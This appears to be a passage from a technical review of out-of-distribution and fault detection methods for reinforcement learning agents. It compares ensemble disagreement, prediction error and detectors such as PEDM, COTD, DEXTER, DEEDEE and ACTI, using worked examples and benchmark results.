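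They trained agents on four simulated tasks, with five seeds per task and a million environment steps per run. A separate ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement among their predictions served as the measure of uncertainty. For each seed and task, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten rollouts of 50 steps from each.

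To measure the error, they trained a decoder that converts latent states into body positions. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the decoded positions with the simulator's at every step. Each curve averages 500 rollouts for one task and one kind of start.

| Starting state | Disagreement during the rollout | Error in body position |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Low throughout | Grows |
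| Unfamiliar | High at first, then quickly falls to the familiar level | Grows |

Disagreement correctly identified the unfamiliar starting states but did not track the error that built up afterwards. The results are curves, with no correlation coefficient to compare with those of Lu and colleagues. The imperfect decoder is probably not the main cause of this error. When the model received a new image at every step, the same decoder gave accurate positions from familiar starts and smaller errors from unfamiliar ones.

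Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to an attractor effect, in which the model's imagined states drift back towards regions well covered by its training data. Suppose a real robot has stumbled, but the model predicts that it has resumed its usual run. All five networks can predict normal running well, so they agree. Their agreement shows that the next step is easy to predict from the imagined state, but doesn't show whether the robot is really in that state.

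If disagreement were summed along the rollout, high disagreement at an unfamiliar starting state would still count toward the total. Summing would help little with rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement stayed low while the prediction error grew.

The effect can also mislead the agent about rewards. From 1,000 random starting states per seed, the model systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. A trained agent appears to perform well in the familiar regions, so the model predicts high rewards for rollouts that drift into them.

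For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined a probabilistic ensemble that predicts joint positions and velocities directly. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and the disagreement among its members stayed high, which would have warned a planner. This comparison and the evidence for the attractor come from plots of selected rollouts, and the researchers call them observations rather than definitive findings.

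Vakalis found partial support in a different kind of image-based model. The model's imagined states moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but they did not show the full pattern that Vakalis had specified in advance as the sign of an attractor. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve the problem and that the latent model itself may have to change.

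## Which methods detect unfamiliar states and changed dynamics

A robot may need to stop or hand control to a person in conditions that its training did not cover. An ensemble of dynamics models provides two possible alarm signals, which respond to different faults: the members' disagreement, available before the robot acts, and the prediction error, available only after it has moved.

### A heavier pendulum

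Suppose a motor turns a pendulum, a uniform rod 1 metre long with a mass of 1 kilogram. When the rod is upright, a torque of 2 newton metres adds 0.30 radians per second to its speed in 0.05 seconds. Five networks predict increases of 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30, whose standard deviation is about 0.006.

Someone then doubles the rod's mass, so the same torque adds only 0.15. The networks receive the same position, speed and torque as before, so their predictions and disagreement do not change. But the prediction error is now 0.15, about 24 times the spread of the predictions.

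Even the prediction error depends on what the robot does. Without friction, a pendulum's mass does not affect how it swings under gravity alone, so a detector that only observes the motion cannot distinguish the heavier rod from the lighter one until the motor pushes it.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, also distinguish unfamiliar states from changed dynamics, and argue that uncertainty estimates cannot detect changed dynamics. This is true when the change happens, but the new dynamics may later carry the robot into unfamiliar states, where disagreement rises. Prediction error can instead miss unfamiliar states, because it stays low when the model extrapolates correctly, which Lu and colleagues found models sometimes do.

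### How researchers score an alarm

Suppose a detector gives four normal steps scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A fault then begins, and the next four steps score 2.5, 5, 6 and 7. The usual summary of the detector's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random faulty step scores higher than a random normal one. The faulty step scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

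An alarm also needs a threshold. A threshold of 4.5 gives no false alarms, and the alarm sounds one step late, on the second faulty step. To catch all four faulty steps, the threshold must be below 2.5, which gives a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent. With a threshold of 10, the alarm never sounds, although the AUROC is still 0.875.

### Early tests on value networks

Some early tests used value or policy networks rather than dynamics models. These tests are only indirect evidence about dynamics models, because a network's estimate of a distant reward may be uncertain even when the next state is easy to predict.

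In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues trained agents to walk from the left half of a small grid to a target in the right half. They then swapped the start and the target, which put the agents in unfamiliar states. They compared fixed-rate MC dropout and concrete dropout with two bootstrap networks. Each bootstrap network had ten outputs that shared hidden layers, and each output was trained on about a fifth of the data.

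Both bootstrap networks gave higher uncertainty in the swapped version than in the familiar one throughout 10,000 training episodes, and adding a fixed random prior function to one of them increased the difference. With both kinds of dropout, uncertainty was higher in the familiar version at some points during training. Osband's objection gives a reason to expect poor results from dropout with a fixed rate, but Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected concrete dropout to do better. Their results are curves from one small task.

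Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared ensembles, MC dropout and DropConnect, which removes random weights instead of random units. They changed the gravity, masses, lengths or forces in cart-pole and pendulum tasks and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They concluded that ensembles detected these changes best overall. Dropout did best on the pendulum, but they did not test it on Pong.

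The evidence for ensembles is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the main tables give the best of several trials. When the cart-pole's pole was four times its normal length, the ensemble's best AUROC was 0.993, but its average over five trials was 0.883, almost the same as DropConnect's 0.880. On Pong, the ensemble was much better at detecting motion blur, but DropConnect was better at detecting the milder levels of random noise.

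The cart-pole and pendulum tests changed the dynamics, so disagreement could rise only if the change led the agent to different states. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used only versions in which the trained agent failed, which probably made such states common.

### Prediction error from a probabilistic ensemble

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built an alarm from prediction error. They called it PEDM, after the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model that it uses. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give its score as

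$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}^{(m,k)}$ is the *k*th next state sampled from the Gaussian of ensemble member *m*. A transition therefore counts as normal if any one of the samples comes close to it. This limits false alarms in noisy states, because the samples there are spread out.

The samples also spread out when the members disagree, so PEDM can miss an unfamiliar state. In the first worked example of disagreement, five members predicted 0.2, 0.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.9 in an unfamiliar state. Ignoring sampling noise, an outcome of 1.0 is 0.1 from the nearest prediction and scores 0.01. The heavier pendulum's outcome is 0.14 from its nearest prediction and scores 0.02. The unfamiliar state therefore looks more normal than the heavier pendulum, even though the members disagree widely about it.

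*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEDM beat the other detectors on almost all of Haider and colleagues' new tests, which changed the dynamics of four simulated tasks, for example by altering gravity. On older tests, PEDM tied with a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead.

#### Testing both kinds of fault

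Prashant and colleagues compared PEDM with value uncertainty from MC dropout and with their own detector, COTD, which uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each compresses the observed next state, then reconstructs it using the previous state. The reconstruction error tends to be large for transitions that were rare in training, whether the state was unfamiliar or the outcome unexpected.

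The table gives AUROC scores. PEDM has no score for unfamiliar states because Prashant and colleagues did not consider it designed to detect them.

| Task | Dropout, unfamiliar states | COTD, unfamiliar states | Dropout, changed physics | PEDM, changed physics | COTD, changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.632 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.853 | 0.860 |
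| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.696 |
| Cart-pole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.737 |

Value uncertainty detected unfamiliar states about as well as COTD on three of the four tasks, but it was worse than COTD at detecting changed physics on every task. On Ant, value uncertainty was usually lower after the physics changed than before.

Cart-pole is a partial exception. When its physics changed, dropout slightly outperformed PEDM, and DropConnect did better still, scoring 0.750. Changed physics may soon tip the unstable pole into unfamiliar positions, which would raise the uncertainty.

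Prashant and colleagues tested the detection of unfamiliar states by comparing common states that have predictable outcomes with rare states that have unpredictable ones. A detector could therefore score well by responding to either the rarity of the states or the noise in their outcomes.

#### The price of a guaranteed detection rate

COTD uses conformal prediction to guarantee a detection rate of 1 − δ. It sorts the reconstruction errors from normal transitions from lowest to highest and sets the threshold a fraction δ of the way up the list. It raises an alarm if all five networks have errors above the threshold.

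With δ = 0.05, each network's error is above the threshold on about 95 per cent of normal transitions. The alarm would go off on 77 per cent of normal transitions (0.95⁵) if the five errors were independent, and on 95 per cent if they always rose and fell together. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate makes the false-positive rate high, and they use several networks to reduce false positives.

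The calibration data contain only normal transitions, so the guarantee also depends on the assumption that errors during a fault are at least as large as normal errors. Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal errors instead would limit false alarms to about 5 per cent for each network, but would not guarantee any detection rate.

### Faults that appear only over several steps

PEDM scores each transition separately, but real faults often persist. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, produces a run of similar errors. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore tested faults that are correlated over time. They trained agents with independent random noise in the observations or states. At a random point in each test episode, they made each noise value depend on an earlier one but kept the size of the noise the same, so any single step still looked much as it did before.

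PEDM did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for noise in the observations and 0.57 for noise in the states. DEXTER, a new detector, beat it in 28 of 30 settings. DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten values of each state variable. It passes them to an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. DEXTER uses neither a dynamics model nor the agent's actions.

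PEDM did better than DEXTER when the dynamics changed abruptly, for example through a much heavier body or a strong constant force. It scored higher in nine of ten tests with severe changes, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 against DEXTER's 0.55 to 0.71. With mild versions of the same changes, DEXTER scored higher in nine of ten. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector together.

#### Adding up weak evidence

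They also added a cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule to each detector. If *A<sub>t</sub>* is the score at step *t* and *Ā* is its normal average, the rule tracks

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A)$$

and sounds the alarm when *S<sub>t</sub>* passes a threshold. Suppose the normal average is 0.5 and a fault raises every score to 0.6. No single score stands out, but the sum grows by 0.1 at each step and passes a threshold of 2 after about 20 steps.

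With this rule, PEDM detected severe changes to the cart-pole within three steps on average, while DEXTER needed 50 or more. But a high AUROC does not guarantee a timely alarm. On Reacher, PEDM took over 190 steps to detect four of the five severe changes, even though its AUROC was at least 0.95 on three of them.

#### DEEDEE

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics for each state variable with two. The first is the mean over a short window of *w* steps. The second measures how similar the newest value *x<sub>w</sub>* is to the others in the window:

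$$k=c\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right),$$

where *c* and σ are constants. Suppose both are 1 and a robot's speed has been 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. If the next speed is 1.0, the similarity is 0.98. If it is 2.0, the similarity falls to 0.02 while the mean only rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE matched or beat other detectors on standard tests, with about 600 times less computation and an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points. It is a useful baseline because a detector based on a dynamics model ought to beat DEEDEE's two simple statistics to justify the extra computation. But DEEDEE ignores actions, so it can detect a heavier pendulum only if the pattern of positions or speeds changes.

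### Disagreement and prediction error compared directly

The July 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues compares ensemble disagreement with PEDM on the same data. A trained agent landed a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, and they introduced nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes for each.

The evaluation compared each step after a fault began with the same step of a normal episode. This matters because many detectors' scores drift during an episode even without a fault. On normal episodes, PEDM and disagreement scores both separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.68. A test that compared steps before a fault with steps after it would count this drift as successful detection.

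PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, at 0.874, while disagreement scored 0.720. But PEDM was the slowest to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334, compared with 132 for disagreement. The delay was largely due to PEDM's strict threshold, which was the highest score on held-out normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile.

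A later, larger study supports this explanation. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors on six tasks, with ten separately trained agents per task. They set the thresholds for PEDM and almost every other detector at the 95th percentile of normal scores. PEDM then raised the alarm after an average of 12.5 steps, compared with 27.1 for disagreement, although the mix of faults also differed from the earlier study's.

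These delays would be hard to achieve in practice, because the threshold allows false alarms on about 5 per cent of normal steps. A robot that takes ten steps a second would average one false alarm every two seconds.

PEDM's average AUROC was 0.917, compared with 0.864 for disagreement. The prediction error of a single deterministic network detected these faults almost as well as the PEDM ensemble, scoring 0.911 with about 1/350 of the computation per transition.

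The averages cover only the four faults that the researchers could scale reliably on every task. Three of them corrupt the observations, which can make a state look unfamiliar and so raise disagreement, and the fourth is a stuck actuator. Faults that change the dynamics themselves met the requirements on only three of the tasks.

The next table gives the AUROC scores for those faults. "Scaled" means every change in state became larger, "gradual" means this effect built up over time, and "one action" means the changes shrank after one particular action. The distance column gives the scores for a detector that measures only how far a state is from the average training state, adjusted for how the state variables vary together.

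| Task and fault | Distance | Disagreement | Single network's error | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, scaled | 0.545 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.790 |
| LunarLander, gradual | 0.533 | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.729 |
| Acrobot, scaled | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| Acrobot, gradual | 0.522 | 0.563 | 0.798 | 0.894 |
| Acrobot, one action | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.565 | 0.622 |
| Breakout, scaled | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
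| Breakout, gradual | 0.769 | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.667 |
| Breakout, one action | 0.419 | 0.519 | 0.610 | 0.600 |

On LunarLander and Acrobot, disagreement was only slightly better than guessing, as expected from the pendulum example. PEDM did much better on most of these faults. It also clearly beat the single network, so the ensemble helped more here than on the four common faults.

On Breakout, a simple video game, disagreement beat PEDM on two of the three faults. Distance from the training data worked almost as well on those two, so they probably produced unfamiliar images. This is evidence that disagreement detects changed dynamics mainly when the change leads to unfamiliar states.

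### Is a forward model enough?

The main purpose of the larger study was to test a new detector, Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI). ACTI trains a forward model, which predicts the next state, and a reverse model, which infers the previous state from the next one and the action. If *q<sub>f</sub>* and *q<sub>r</sub>* are the probability densities that the two models give to a transition, ACTI computes

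$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t), \qquad z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)},$$

where μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the mean and standard deviation of *i<sub>t</sub>* at the same time step of normal episodes. The final score is the average of *z* over the last 20 steps. The researchers hoped that a transition that was merely hard to predict would get a low density from both models, so that the difference would cancel out the difficulty.

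ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the 15 detectors, at 0.958. A control version with only the forward model had an AUROC that differed by 0.002, which was not statistically significant, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version.

Averaging over time explains much of ACTI's success. ACTI's AUROC was 0.041 higher than PEDM's. At the middle level of fault severity, averaging 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040 and added four steps of delay. Adjusting for the time step raised it by 0.009. Across all severities, giving the models the action raised it by 0.010.

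Averaging scores over time can make a fault much easier to detect. Suppose the scores are independent and Gaussian, and a fault raises their mean by half a standard deviation. A single score then has an AUROC of 0.64. Averaging 20 scores reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5, which raises the AUROC to 0.94. Real scores are correlated over time, so the gain is smaller. PEDM scores each transition separately, so an engineer who already has a dynamics model could probably improve its alarm just by averaging recent errors.

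ACTI's advantage was largest for the mildest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. At the highest severities, the advantage shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02. The adjustment for the time step may be hard to use on a robot that works continuously, because the robot's experience does not divide into episodes with comparable steps. All six tasks were simulations, and every fault began at a fixed time.

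### Anchored ensembles and Gaussian processes

None of these comparisons includes an anchored ensemble or a Gaussian process (GP) dynamics model as a detector. Sedlmeier and colleagues mention Pearce and colleagues' anchored method as a possible next step. Their bootstrap network with a random prior function is the closest method tested, but it estimated values rather than dynamics.

Anchored ensembles and Gaussian processes should both detect unfamiliar states well, because far from the data an anchored ensemble can keep its prior disagreement and a GP's variance returns to its prior value. But neither method's uncertainty would change if someone doubled the pendulum's mass.

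An engineer could detect changed dynamics with a GP by dividing the prediction error by the predicted standard deviation. In the earlier worked example, the GP's total variance was 0.02 at the observation and 1.01 three length scales away. An error of 0.5 is therefore 3.5 standard deviations at the familiar input but only 0.5 at the unfamiliar one. The engineer could use this ratio to detect a weakened motor in a familiar pose, but would need a second alarm based on the variance to detect an unfamiliar state.
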